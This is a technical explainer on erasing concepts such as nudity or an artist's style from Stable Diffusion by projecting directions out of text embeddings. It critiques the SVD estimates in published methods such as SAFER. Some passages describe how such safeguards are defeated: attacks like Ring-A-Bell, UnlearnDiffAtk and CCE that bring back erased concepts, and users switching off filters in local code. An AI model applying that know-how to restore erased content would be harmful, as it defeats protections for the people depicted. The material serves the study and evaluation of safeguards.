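# Erasing Concepts from Text Embeddings with Singular Value Decomposition and Sparse Autoencoders

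## How a text embedding steers an image, and what it means to erase a concept from it

Concept erasure removes one chosen concept from the images a text-to-image model produces, while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. The target concept may be an artist's style, a celebrity's face, a kind of object, or nudity, and the concepts that should survive are called retained concepts. People want erasure because these models learn from huge collections of images from the web. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the image generator's training data contain adult material and that the model is not fit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

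Some erasure methods edit the text embedding, the sequence of vectors that the model produces from a prompt. They use singular value decomposition (SVD) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate which directions in the embedding space represent the target concept, then remove or weaken those directions. Most published results are for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, and come from the papers that proposed the methods.

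### From prompt to image

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "a man without glasses" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It puts a start-of-text token in front and fills the remaining places with end-of-text (EOT) tokens up to a fixed total. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024), the total is 77 tokens, each of which ends up as a vector of 768 numbers. This prompt therefore has one start token, four word tokens and 72 EOT tokens, one of which marks the end of the text while the other 71 are padding.

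Each token begins as a fixed vector from a lookup table. The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, then passes the 77 vectors through a stack of transformer layers, which share information between them. The output is the text embedding, which contains one token embedding per token. Stable Diffusion uses this encoder without training it further, and according to CompVis, the rest of the model receives the whole sequence, not a pooled summary. All 72 EOT vectors therefore reach the part of the model that makes the picture.

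That part works in a compressed space, as Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder shrinks a 512 by 512 pixel picture to a latent, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. During training, a network called the denoiser receives latents mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise, with the squared error of its prediction as the loss. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the denoiser predicts, often in fifty steps.

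The text enters through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. In each layer a query matrix turns the current state of every image location into a query, while a key matrix and a value matrix turn every token embedding into a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as Q, K and V, and d the length of a query, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

At each location, the layer compares the query with all 77 keys, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to return a weighted average of the 77 values. Keys and values are linear functions of the token embedding, so removing a component from a token embedding also removes its contribution to that token's key and value. A single edit before the first denoising step therefore affects every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.

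How strongly the text pulls on the image depends on a further device, classifier-free guidance. At each step the program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (the university course notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* has the loop in code), and combines the two predictions:

ε = ε_empty + s · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The guidance scale s is often 7.5. To prepare v1.4 for guidance, its developers left out the text for 10% of the examples in the last stage of training. Rombach and colleagues found that guidance greatly improves the images. But it also multiplies any difference the text makes. If erasure leaves a faint remnant of the target concept in the text embedding, and that remnant shifts the predicted noise, a scale of 7.5 makes the shift 7.5 times as large.

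### Why deleting the word is not enough

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trace the flow of information inside CLIP's text encoder to two design choices. The encoder has a causal mask, so a token takes in information only from the tokens before it. It also has no padding mask, so the padding tokens take in information too. In the example prompt, the vector for "man" is the same as in the prompt "a man", because "glasses" comes later. All 72 EOT tokens come after "glasses", so they all take in its meaning. The start token has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt.

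Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses when prompted with "a man without glasses". Li and colleagues report a detection score of 0.819 for glasses across 1,000 images. The man still wore glasses when they set only the vector for "glasses" to zero in the text embedding, or only the EOT vectors. The glasses disappeared when they set both to zero, but this often changed the rest of the picture too.

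The vectors for ordinary words also absorb the concept if those words come later in the prompt. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) added the word "naked" to a prompt that contained "smile" and compared the attention maps, which show how much weight each image location gives to each token. The maps for "smile" and for the EOT tokens both changed. After they removed the vector for "naked", v1.4 could still generate sexual content from what the other vectors had absorbed.

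Researchers differ on how much of the prompt the padding carries. In *Padding Tone* (2025), images generated from a prompt's padding vectors alone were much closer to the prompt than images generated from the padding of an empty prompt, although most of the meaning remained with the words. Li and colleagues replaced the word vectors with a single randomly chosen EOT vector and obtained images with similar content. Yu and colleagues found that masking some padding vectors had a negligible effect, while masking the same number of word vectors changed the image a great deal. These results can be reconciled. If 72 vectors are near-copies of one another, removing a few has little effect because the others supply the same information, so the test is weak evidence about what the whole set contains. But the copies are imperfect. Yu and colleagues found that padding matters less the further it is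 from the words, and in *STEDiff* (2026) the similarity between the first EOT vector and later ones fell much more sharply for complex prompts than for simple ones. An edit that fits the first EOT vector may therefore fit the seventieth poorly.

### What counts as erasure

The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines concept erasure as suppressing a model's ability to generate or express specific concepts without retraining it on altered data. Three related practices are easy to confuse with it.

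Prompt filtering rejects or rewrites a request before the model runs, typically because the request contains a listed word. Filtering fails on implicit prompts, which evoke the target concept without naming it. Tu and colleagues give the example "assassin striking its victim by bouguereau", which leads v1.4 to produce nudity even though the prompt contains no word that a filter would list.

Image filters check the finished picture. The Safety Checker that often accompanies Stable Diffusion compares the picture's embedding with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks the picture if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The generator is unchanged, and anyone who runs the program on their own machine can switch the filter off. Xie and colleagues criticize filters for this, but an edit that a program applies to the text embedding at generation time has the same weakness, because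 it leaves the model's weights unchanged and a user with access to the code can skip it. Such an edit erases a concept in the sense that it acts on the concept's representation rather than on words or finished pictures, but the model keeps its ability to generate the concept.

Machine unlearning, in the strict sense, aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular training examples, for instance because a person has invoked a legal right to have their data deleted. Concept erasure instead targets a concept, which the model may have learned from millions of pictures, none of them decisive. The term "unlearning" is used loosely, and the benchmark UnlearnCanvas tests concept erasure despite its name.

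An edit can act in three places. It can change the text embedding, as the SVD and SAE methods discussed so far do. It can change the cross-attention weights, meaning the key and value matrices, so that the layers respond differently to the same embedding. Or it can change the denoiser's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing the image. Xie and colleagues say that text edits take little compute and transfer easily between models but are more sensitive to paraphrase, and that edits deeper in the denoiser are stronger but take more compute. Their ratings are qualitative and somewhat inconsistent. They rate closed-form edits of the text encoder as moderate at preserving the model's other abilities in one table and high in another.

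### Directions, projections and dictionaries

Erasing a concept with linear algebra assumes that meanings behave roughly like vectors that can be added and subtracted. There is some evidence that addition works. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) summed the vectors for "dog" and "hat" into a single composite token, from which the model drew the attributes of both. Subtraction may not work equally well, so it has to be tested.

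Each token embedding can be drawn in two dimensions as an arrow from the origin, though the real space has 768. Suppose that one line through the origin carries the meaning "glasses". The line is a subspace because adding or scaling arrows on it always gives another arrow on it. An arrow of length one along the line is an orthonormal basis for the subspace. A subspace of several dimensions needs one such arrow per dimension, all at right angles to one another, and together they form the columns of a matrix V. The concept subspace is the span of the few directions estimated to carry the target concept.

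Orthogonal projection removes the part of an arrow x that lies inside the subspace:

x − V Vᵀ x

Suppose the basis arrow is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the token embedding is x = (2, 1). The component of x along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the line along v and so has no "glasses" component. The same subtraction leaves a retained concept unchanged if it is at right angles to the line, but an arrow at 60 degrees to the line keeps 87% of its length, and one at 20 degrees keeps only 34%. This shortening is the simplest source of collateral damage, the worsening of images of retained concepts.

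SVD supplies candidates for V. Imagine the tips of many arrows, all from prompts about glasses, as dots that form a long thin cloud through the origin. The first singular direction runs along the length of the cloud; the squared components of all the arrows add up to more along it than along any other line. The next direction is the best one at right angles to it, and so on through all 768 dimensions. In symbols, with the arrows as the rows of a matrix R,

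R = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are the directions, Σ holds the singular values in descending order, and U records how much of each direction goes into each row. The square of a singular value is the sum of squares along its direction. Li and colleagues used the decomposition to measure how repetitive the EOT vectors are. On average over 100 images, about eight directions were enough to rebuild all of a prompt's EOT vectors so closely that the picture hardly changed. One caution applies from the start. SVD ranks directions by size and has no access to meaning, so if every example prompt about glasses also mentions a man, a leading direction may well carry "man".

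A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction and, for a given input, an activation that measures how strongly the feature is present. An edit can therefore reduce the activations of only the features associated with the target concept.

Xie and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to May 2025, group the SVD and SAE methods together because both estimate the components of the text embedding that belong to a concept and then edit them. They call this class "principal components-based embedding modification". The name suits SVD better, because SAE features need not be orthogonal and can far outnumber the dimensions of the embedding space.

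### How researchers score an erasure

The usual test for nudity uses I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users, many of which look innocent. Researchers generate an image for each prompt and count the exposed body parts found by a detector called NudeNet. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, Tu and colleagues report 743 detections for the unedited v1.4, of which 381 are armpits, bellies and feet. Including these parts can reverse a ranking. In the same table, UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights, has 182 detections, and GIE, which trains an adapter, has 232. Without armpits, bellies and feet, UCE has 62 and GIE has 59. The count also depends on what the detector recognises, so a model that produced only grey fog would score zero.

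To check that the model still works otherwise, researchers generate images for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and compute two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with real ones as sets. An image-recognition network turns every image into a feature vector, each set of vectors gets a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, and the distance is

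‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity, usually times 100, between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the caption; higher is better. In Tu and colleagues' table, the unedited v1.4 has an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34. After erasing nudity, MACE, a method that modifies the model's weights, has a better FID, 13.42, but a worse CLIP score, 29.41. The better FID is unlikely to mean that the erasure improved the model's images, because FID measures how close they are to a set of photographs, not to what the unedited model would have drawn. FID also doesn't measure whether an image fits its caption, and the CLIP score measures that fit only coarsely. Since captions of everyday scenes seldom name a painter or an actor, both scores can stay the same even when erasing Van Gogh ruins the model's imitations of Monet.

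For objects, styles and faces, researchers test erasure with a trained classifier. They report how often it still recognises the target concept in images from prompts that ask for it, where lower is better, and how often it recognises retained concepts, where higher is better. The names of these measures vary confusingly. Xie and colleagues, for example, give a formula for an "erasure success rate" under which a lower value means a better erasure. Because a classifier can only choose among the labels it has, it may label a smeared image, or one that keeps half of Van Gogh's brushwork, as another painter's work, and the erasure would then count as a success.

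UnlearnCanvas measures this with three accuracies, using its own fine-tuned copy of v1.4 with 20 object classes and a range of artistic styles. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts for the target concept in which the classifier does *not* recognise it. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the classifier's accuracy on the other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining 19 objects when the target is an object. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is its accuracy on concepts of the other kind, here the styles. All three should be high, and UA alone can be very misleading. For example, UCE reaches a UA of 94.31% on objects, but its IRA is 39.35% and its CRA is 34.67%, according to the benchmark figures reprinted by Tu and colleagues. The prompts all follow one template that names an object and a style, so the benchmark doesn't test implicit prompts. IRA also averages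 over many concepts, so heavy damage to the target's one or two nearest neighbours barely lowers it.

The last measure, the attack success rate, is how often inputs designed to bring back the target concept succeed. The attack Ring-A-Bell extracts a sensitive concept from pairs of prompts, then searches for a prompt that carries it. UnlearnDiffAtk guides its search with the diffusion model's own ability to classify images. A detector or classifier decides whether an attack succeeded, so its errors affect the rate. A high rate proves that the concept is recoverable, but a low rate shows only that these particular attacks failed with the computing time and access that the testers allowed. For example, the attack CCE learns a new input vector for a made-up word, which someone who can only type prompts cannot enter.

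## Estimating a concept's directions from example prompts with singular value decomposition

To estimate a concept's directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), a researcher writes many prompts that all contain the concept but differ in everything else, then runs them through the text encoder. The researcher stacks the output vectors as the rows of a matrix and uses its leading right singular vectors as a basis for the concept subspace. The researcher hopes that the prompts share only the concept, so that it accounts for more of the matrix than anything that varies between them.

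Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the simplest version of this approach in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*. Their method, SAFER, fills templates such as "A painting of ⟨object⟩ inspired by the style of ⟨concept⟩" with different objects and keeps a single direction. Because they doubt that words can capture a style, they replace the painter's name with a made-up word and fit that word's input vector to a reference painting, a technique called textual inversion.

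Tu and colleagues had GPT-4 list words for nudity, such as "unclothed" and "bare", and then write sentences using them. From each sentence they kept the vectors of the nudity words and the EOT tokens, 4,769 vectors in all, and they used the first five SVD directions. They required only that each sentence mention a man or a woman. This kept the settings varied, but every sentence contains a person as well as nudity, and SVD can't separate the two.

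### Left and right singular vectors

If the vectors for N prompts, each with d numbers, form the rows of R = U Σ Vᵀ, the basis for the concept's directions has to come from the right singular vectors (the columns of V), because they also have d entries each. The left singular vectors (the columns of U) have N entries, one per prompt.

Both papers take the concept's directions from U, the matrix of left singular vectors. Chen and colleagues select "the first left singular vector" and project with I − U₁U₁ᵀ. Tu and colleagues' pseudocode uses the first k columns of U as the basis, although their text places the subspace in the d-dimensional embedding space. Neither formula works as printed unless the number of prompts equals d. With Tu and colleagues' figures, a left singular vector has 4,769 entries, but a token embedding has 768. This looks like a notation error, and the code behind the published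 images presumably uses V or stacks the prompts as columns, which swaps the roles of U and V. In Tu and colleagues' method, the problem affects only a later repair step, because the step that suppresses the concept uses all three factors of the decomposition.

### The signal model and the step that fails

Why should the leading direction be the concept? Chen and colleagues argue from a model in which the vector of prompt i is a sum of three parts:

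eᵢ = αᵢ v + oᵢ + κᵢ

Here v is the concept's direction, αᵢ is how strongly prompt i expresses it, oᵢ is the object's contribution, and κᵢ is everything else. Chen and colleagues assume that oᵢ and κᵢ are independent across prompts and average to zero. The right singular vectors of R are the eigenvectors of RᵀR, which is the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all prompts. (They write RRᵀ, again because they mix up rows and columns.) They set the expected object term to zero "due to the independence of oᵢ" and do the same for the remainder, which leaves a matrix whose only direction is v.

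That step is wrong. Independence and a zero mean do make the cross terms vanish, so the expected product of one prompt's object part with another's is zero. But RᵀR multiplies each prompt's object part with itself. The expectation of oᵢoᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix of the objects, C_o, and it is zero only if changing the object never changes the embedding. A bet that pays +1 or −1 on a fair coin has a mean of zero, but its average square is one. If αᵢ is also independent of the other two parts, the correct result is

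E[RᵀR] / N = E[α²] v vᵀ + C_o + C_κ

Now v is the leading direction only under further assumptions. It is if objects and remainders scatter equally in every direction, which is unlikely when the objects are dogs, boats and churches. It is also approximately the leading direction if the concept term is much larger than the scatter in any single direction. Whether the concept term is that large has to be measured, and writing more prompts doesn't change the answer, because no term on the right-hand side shrinks as N grows.

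The assumption of a zero mean causes a bigger problem. Suppose that all text embeddings share a common part m, whatever the prompt is about:

eᵢ = m + αᵢ v + oᵢ + κᵢ

Without centring, the largest term in the matrix is likely to come from m plus the average amount of v, and the leading direction points along that sum. Subtracting the mean of the concept prompts removes both m and the average amount of v, leaving the concept only as variation in αᵢ. That variation may be very small, since every prompt contains the concept by design. Chen and colleagues say they assume the embeddings are mean-centred "to simplify notation", but their printed algorithm passes the embeddings to SVD with no centring step. A small example shows the problems with both versions.

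### A worked example

In a simplified example, each prompt is represented by a vector with three coordinates. Axis 1 represents what all prompts have in common, axis 2 the concept, and axis 3 the object. Two prompts that contain the concept with different objects have the vectors (10, 3, 2) and (10, 3, −2). Two neutral prompts, with the same objects but without the concept, have the vectors (10, 0, 2) and (10, 0, −2).

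Applying SVD to the two concept prompts without centring gives the leading direction (10, 3, 0)/√109, or about (0.958, 0.287, 0). This direction lies 17 degrees from the common axis and 73 degrees from the concept axis. The neutral prompt (10, 0, 2) has a component of 9.58 along it, and removing that component leaves about (0.83, −2.75, 2). The removal eliminates most of the neutral prompt's common part and changes its concept component from zero to a negative value.

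The projection maps the concept prompt (10, 3, 2) to (0, 0, 2), which removes its axis 2 component. It also moves the prompt's neutral twin, so the distance between the two falls only from 3 to 2.87, and they remain almost as distinguishable as before. In general, if the common part has size m, the concept has size a at right angles to it, and there is little other scatter, then the leading direction is closer to the concept than to the common part only when a is larger than m.

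Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean of the rows before applying SVD. The mean here is (10, 3, 0), and subtracting it from the two concept prompts leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). PCA therefore returns the object axis instead of the concept's direction.

Subtracting the mean of the neutral prompts from the mean of the concept prompts gives (10, 3, 0) − (10, 0, 0) = (0, 3, 0), which lies along the concept axis.

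| Estimate | Direction removed | Concept prompt (10, 3, 2) becomes | Neutral prompt (10, 0, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD without centring | (0.958, 0.287, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0.83, −2.75, 2) |
| PCA after centring | (0, 0, 1) | (10, 3, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |
| Difference from neutral mean | (0, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 2) | (10, 0, 2) |

The estimated direction depends on how the neutral prompts are used. One could subtract their mean from each concept prompt and then run SVD on the results, (0, 3, 2) and (0, 3, −2). The sum of squares is 18 on the concept axis and 8 on the object axis, so the first SVD direction is the concept axis. If the objects had been at plus and minus 4, the object axis would have had a sum of 32 and would have come first instead. The difference of the two means avoids this problem because the objects cancel when averaged. Subtracting the matching neutral prompt from each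 concept prompt also works, since it gives (0, 3, 0) however large the object part is.

As evidence for their model, Chen and colleagues ran SVD on prompts about Monet's style and on prompts about airplanes. In both cases the first component accounted for far more of the variance than the second. In the example, the first component accounts for 96.5% of the sum of squares for the concept prompts, but it also accounts for 96.2% for the *neutral* prompts. So if the common part is still in the vectors, we would expect a dominant first component from any set of prompts. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the first direction erased Van Gogh's style in their images, while removing the second did not. This result is not conclusive either, because the example behaves the same way even though its first direction is mostly the common part.

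Real images may be less badly affected than these toy vectors, since retained objects had moderate losses in Chen and colleagues' tests. The word learned through textual inversion might help. If it expresses the style much more strongly than a typed name would, the leading direction moves closer to the concept.

### How much CLIP embeddings have in common

CLIP embeddings share a common direction. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings is well above zero, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. The effect appears even in networks with random weights and on inputs of pure noise, which suggests that much of the common part is unrelated to meaning.

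*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 among MS-COCO captions and among MS-COCO images, which drops to zero once the mean is subtracted. For unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean (up to a small correction for pairing a vector with itself), so the mean has a length of about 0.55. At least 30% of the total sum of squares therefore lies along one direction, whereas a random direction would account for a fraction of 1%. Prompts from a single template about a single painter should resemble one another much more than MS-COCO captions, which describe all sorts of scenes.

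The embeddings of short labels also cluster. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) compared the ten class names of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, with a broad list of other class names, nearly all unrelated. The text embeddings were still tightly clustered, and BLIP, another vision-language model, showed the same pattern.

The strength of the common part varies between embeddings. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) measures how common a sample is by its conformity, which is the expected cosine similarity between its embedding and the rest of a set. If ordinary prompts have the highest conformity, removing the common direction would change them the most, although an erasure should leave them unchanged.

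These figures are for pooled vectors, one per text, in the space where CLIP compares texts with images. Stable Diffusion instead uses the token embeddings, and the part they share across prompts may be larger or smaller. The start token's embedding is identical in every prompt.

### Estimating by contrast

If the common part is the problem, the remedy is to work with differences, as several papers on neighbouring problems do. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, explain when subtraction isolates a concept. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of one vector per factor, say one for the style and one for the object. This holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings doesn't depend on the factors they share. A decomposable set can be written as

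u = u₀ + u_style + u_object

where u₀ is the mean of the whole set and the vectors for each factor sum to zero. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words". They point out that the origin of the embedding space has no special meaning and doesn't correspond to an empty prompt. Uncentred SVD measures every vector from that origin, which is why the common part dominates it.

Real embeddings are only approximately decomposable, but the best approximation is easy to compute. With equal weights, the ideal word for a style is the average of all embeddings with that style minus the overall average. The difference of means in the worked example is therefore the difference between two ideal words, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence.

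The approximation is poor where factors interact. Trager and colleagues give the example of combining colours with "bike" and "house", where "green house" has a meaning of its own. They also prove that CLIP embeddings are decomposable only if the factors are independent given any image.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, build concept subspaces from differences between the denoiser's outputs rather than text embeddings. For a concept such as sex, they compare the predicted noise for "a man" with the predicted noise for "a woman". For a style, they use several prompts, such as "a mathematician in Impressionist style", and subtract the prediction for a baseline prompt x₀ from each. They stack the differences as columns, so the left singular vectors give the concept's directions. They prove that such differences span the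 concept's subspace if the concept and the rest of the prompt affect separate aspects of the image, an assumption they call causal separability. The assumption fails for sex and species together, because a male deer has antlers and a man does not, and their edits failed in that case too.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues changed the style of 49 unlikely subjects, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and had ten people rank the results. The raters preferred concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, compared with 16.2% for prompting the model directly and 16.4% for adding the style's prediction without projecting it onto the subspace. This is decent evidence that differences between prompts can separate style from content. But the method recomputes the subspace at every denoising step, and Wang and colleagues caution that their results on the size of concept subspaces may not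 hold for other representations, which would include text embeddings.

A comparison of raw and contrasted prompts comes from research on social bias. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, first tried a plain projection. They put the embeddings of prompts that describe an unwanted attribute into the columns of a matrix A and removed everything those columns span:

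P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Because the columns are raw embeddings, their span includes the common part if there is one. Chuang and colleagues then added what they call calibration. They collected pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and looked for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ and makes the two members of each pair nearly equal. If the pair differences form the columns of a matrix with the SVD U Σ Vᵀ, the solution is

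P = P₀ · U(I + λ′Σ²)⁻¹Uᵀ

where λ′ sets the strength of the calibration. A direction with singular value σ keeps 1/(1 + λ′σ²) of its length, so directions in which the pairs differ a lot nearly vanish and the others remain almost as they were. In effect this is a graded version of projection, and no one has to choose a number of directions.

Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads classifiers, with a classifier made from CLIP text embeddings. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 39.6% without an edit, 48.1% after plain projection and 74.0% with calibration added. On CelebA, where gender misleads a classifier of hair colour, plain projection made the worst group worse, from 75.9% to 61.4%, and calibration raised it to 82.2%. (The row of results with the 61.4% also appears under another encoder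 on Waterbirds, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

This gives contrast qualified support. Calibration without P₀ did well on CelebA but lost accuracy on Waterbirds, so the raw prompts contributed something there. The common part also may not be why plain projection is weak, because a classifier compares the scores of several classes for the same image, and any part that all classes share cancels out. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to noisy estimates from a handful of prompts.

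For image generation with Stable Diffusion 2.1, they used only the pair differences. They estimated the matrix from 80 job titles and tested it on 20 others. For these 20, the average distance between the embeddings of two prompts that differ only in gender fell from 0.54 to 0.16, so the direction carries over to new professions, though imperfectly. At the strength they chose, a difference shared by every profession would have shrunk to under 1% of its length, so most of the remaining 0.16 is specific to the profession.

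The images changed less than the embeddings. For the unseen professions, the distance from an even split of men and women fell from 0.412 to 0.354. This is a weak test of erasure, because making the embeddings of "male doctor" and "female doctor" nearly equal doesn't determine what the model draws for "doctor". Still, a well-estimated direction does not guarantee the desired picture. For debiasing, linear estimates nonetheless seem competitive with trained ones. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) found no systematic fairness advantage from training an additional network to map the embeddings.

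One difficulty with contrasting prompts is choosing what to put in the neutral one. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces "artistic nude silhouette" with "casual clothing" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The difference between the two prompts contains nudity, but also "artistic", "silhouette" and the absence of clothes, so an edit along it would also affect prompts about clothing. Similarly, subtracting prompts about Monet from prompts about Van Gogh gives a direction that contains both painters, so removing it would also damage outputs for Monet prompts. Subtracting the average over many painters would spread the damage across them, so each would be affected less.

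### How many directions a concept needs

Wang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions, because one value serves as the baseline. Sex with two values, for example, needs one direction. A style that combines several finer attributes, such as colour and brushstroke, needs at most the sum of their separate limits. Trager and colleagues derive the same count plus one for decomposable text embeddings, where the extra dimension represents the part the embeddings have in common. Erasing a concept that is simply present or absent would need one direction.

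Cai and colleagues argue that broad concepts such as nudity and violence have several modes, and that a single direction covers only some of them. For violence, the modes include bloodshed, gunfights and riots. Simple geometry supports this argument. Suppose the three modes are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Their average lies at the same angle to each, and projecting it out leaves each mode with 82% of its length. Removing all three directions would delete the modes completely, but it would also remove those directions from every other prompt.

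Cai and colleagues therefore handle the modes separately. For each broad concept, they wrote 400 prompts with neutral counterparts, generated four images per prompt with v1.4, and encoded the images with CLIP. They took the differences between images with and without the concept, grouped these into clusters, and learned a short sequence of input vectors for each cluster to match its centre. When a user's prompt is similar enough to one of these sequences, the program steers the denoiser away from that sequence only, so the other modes don't affect the result.

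In their own measurements, an image classifier flagged 5.2% of the resulting images on I2P prompts as inappropriate, compared with 35.6% for the unedited model. This doesn't prove that several directions are necessary, because TRCE, a weight-editing method they present as an example of partial erasure, reached 5.7% and had lower rates for illegal activity and shocking content. The methods also differ in much more than the number of directions.

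Researchers choose the number of directions by rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues take the fewest singular vectors that together account for more than a set share of the variance. This is reasonable for differences between embeddings, but on raw embeddings it can select too few, because the common part alone may reach the threshold, as it did in the worked example with 96.5%. Tu and colleagues chose five directions for nudity by trying several values and checking the images, and they use ten for objects. Because they apply SVD to raw token embeddings, the first direction may well be mostly the common part, and the later ones may remove much of the concept.

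### One vector per prompt or one per token

The signal model represents a prompt as a single vector, but the encoder returns 77 vectors, and an edit has to act on those. The vector of the first EOT token is a natural choice for estimating a direction because it summarises the prompt, but that direction may not suit the vectors of ordinary words, whose common part may differ. The start token's vector carries no information about the prompt, so there is nothing to erase from it, but a projection still removes any component it has along the estimated direction, which can do harm.

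Tu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by putting word vectors and EOT vectors into the same matrix. To erase an object, they insert different styles into the template "an image of {object} in {artistic style} style". The object's name comes before the style, and the encoder's causal mask prevents a word's vector from depending on later words, so the object's rows are all copies of one vector and only the EOT rows vary. The same template works better for erasing a style, because the changing object comes before the style's name and so affects its vector.

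Because of the mask, some of the nudity rows contain little unrelated context. In "A nude man spoke ardently at the fundraiser", the vector for "nude" contains context only from the start token and "A". Information about the man and the fundraiser enters through the EOT rows.

Comparing two prompts token by token also requires their tokens to line up. Deleting "nude" from that sentence moves every later word one position earlier, and each vector depends partly on its position. Replacing "nude" with a word that has the same number of tokens keeps the positions fixed, but the difference between the vectors then also includes the replacement's meaning.

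## Projecting the concept subspace out of every prompt

The simplest way to use an estimated direction is to remove it from every token embedding of every prompt, whether or not the prompt relates to the target concept. In SAFER, which works this way, Chen and colleagues learn a made-up word from a picture, estimate one direction u from prompts that contain the word, and build the removal of u into the model's weights. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4. No measurements by independent groups appear below.

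### Learning the concept from a picture

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to the encoder's lookup table and trains only that word's input vector, with the rest of the model frozen. Training uses the denoiser's usual noise-prediction task on a reference picture, with the word in a template such as "A painting in the style of S*", and gradient descent adjusts the vector to reduce the error. After training, the word can be used in any prompt.

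Gal and colleagues offer some support for defining a concept by pictures instead of words. The words their method learned from pictures reproduced particular objects more faithfully than captions written by people. But many of those objects, such as one specific mug, had no name that would make the model draw them, whereas v1.4 imitates Van Gogh very well when a prompt contains his name.

Estimating the direction from a typed name has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues used prompts containing "Claude Monet", and the edit erased Monet's style when a prompt simply gave his name. But the style remained strong when the prompt also asked for "the style of water lily", and it survived in a prompt that mentioned "impression sunrise", after one of his paintings.

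Gal and colleagues typically train a word on three to five pictures, so that it captures what the pictures share. SAFER trains each word on a single painting, and the training error falls when the word helps to reproduce any feature of that painting, including its subject. A word learned from Monet's *Water Lilies* may therefore represent lilies and water as well as brushwork. Projecting out the direction from this word removed the style from a prompt that mentioned both "water lily" and Monet, but left traces of it for "impression sunrise". Chen and colleagues conclude that one painting can't represent so varied a style, but the results are equally consistent with the word having partly encoded the subject.

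They also say that SAFER needs no additional training. It doesn't train the model's weights, but it does use textual inversion, which is itself an optimisation. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps per concept, which took about two hours on two V100 graphics cards with an earlier model. SAFER repeats the procedure for every reference painting it uses. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports an edit that takes a few seconds, because both of its steps have exact formulas.

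### From a direction to new weights

As a matrix, the projection that removes a direction u of length one is

P = I − u uᵀ

If the program applies P to a token embedding x, a cross-attention layer computes the key W_K P x instead of W_K x. Since W_K(Px) = (W_K P)x, the program can multiply the two matrices once, in advance, and store the result:

W_K P = W_K − (W_K u) uᵀ

The same goes for the value matrix. Replacing the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer has exactly the same effect as projecting every token embedding, and it adds no computation when the model generates an image. Chen and colleagues write the product in the other order, as P times the weight matrix, which is correct only if token embeddings are rows.

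Folding P into the weights also changes the prediction for an empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance subtracts. Many programs let users replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid. After SAFER has erased nudity, the word "nudity" in a negative prompt would also have much less effect.

Changing the sign of the edit strengthens the concept:

I + c u uᵀ

This matrix multiplies the component along u by 1 + c, so c = 0 changes nothing and c = −1 removes the component, as before. Chen and colleagues applied it to a prompt for a painting of a sunflower and another for a village, neither of which named a style. Van Gogh's swirling strokes gradually appeared as they raised c with the random seed fixed.

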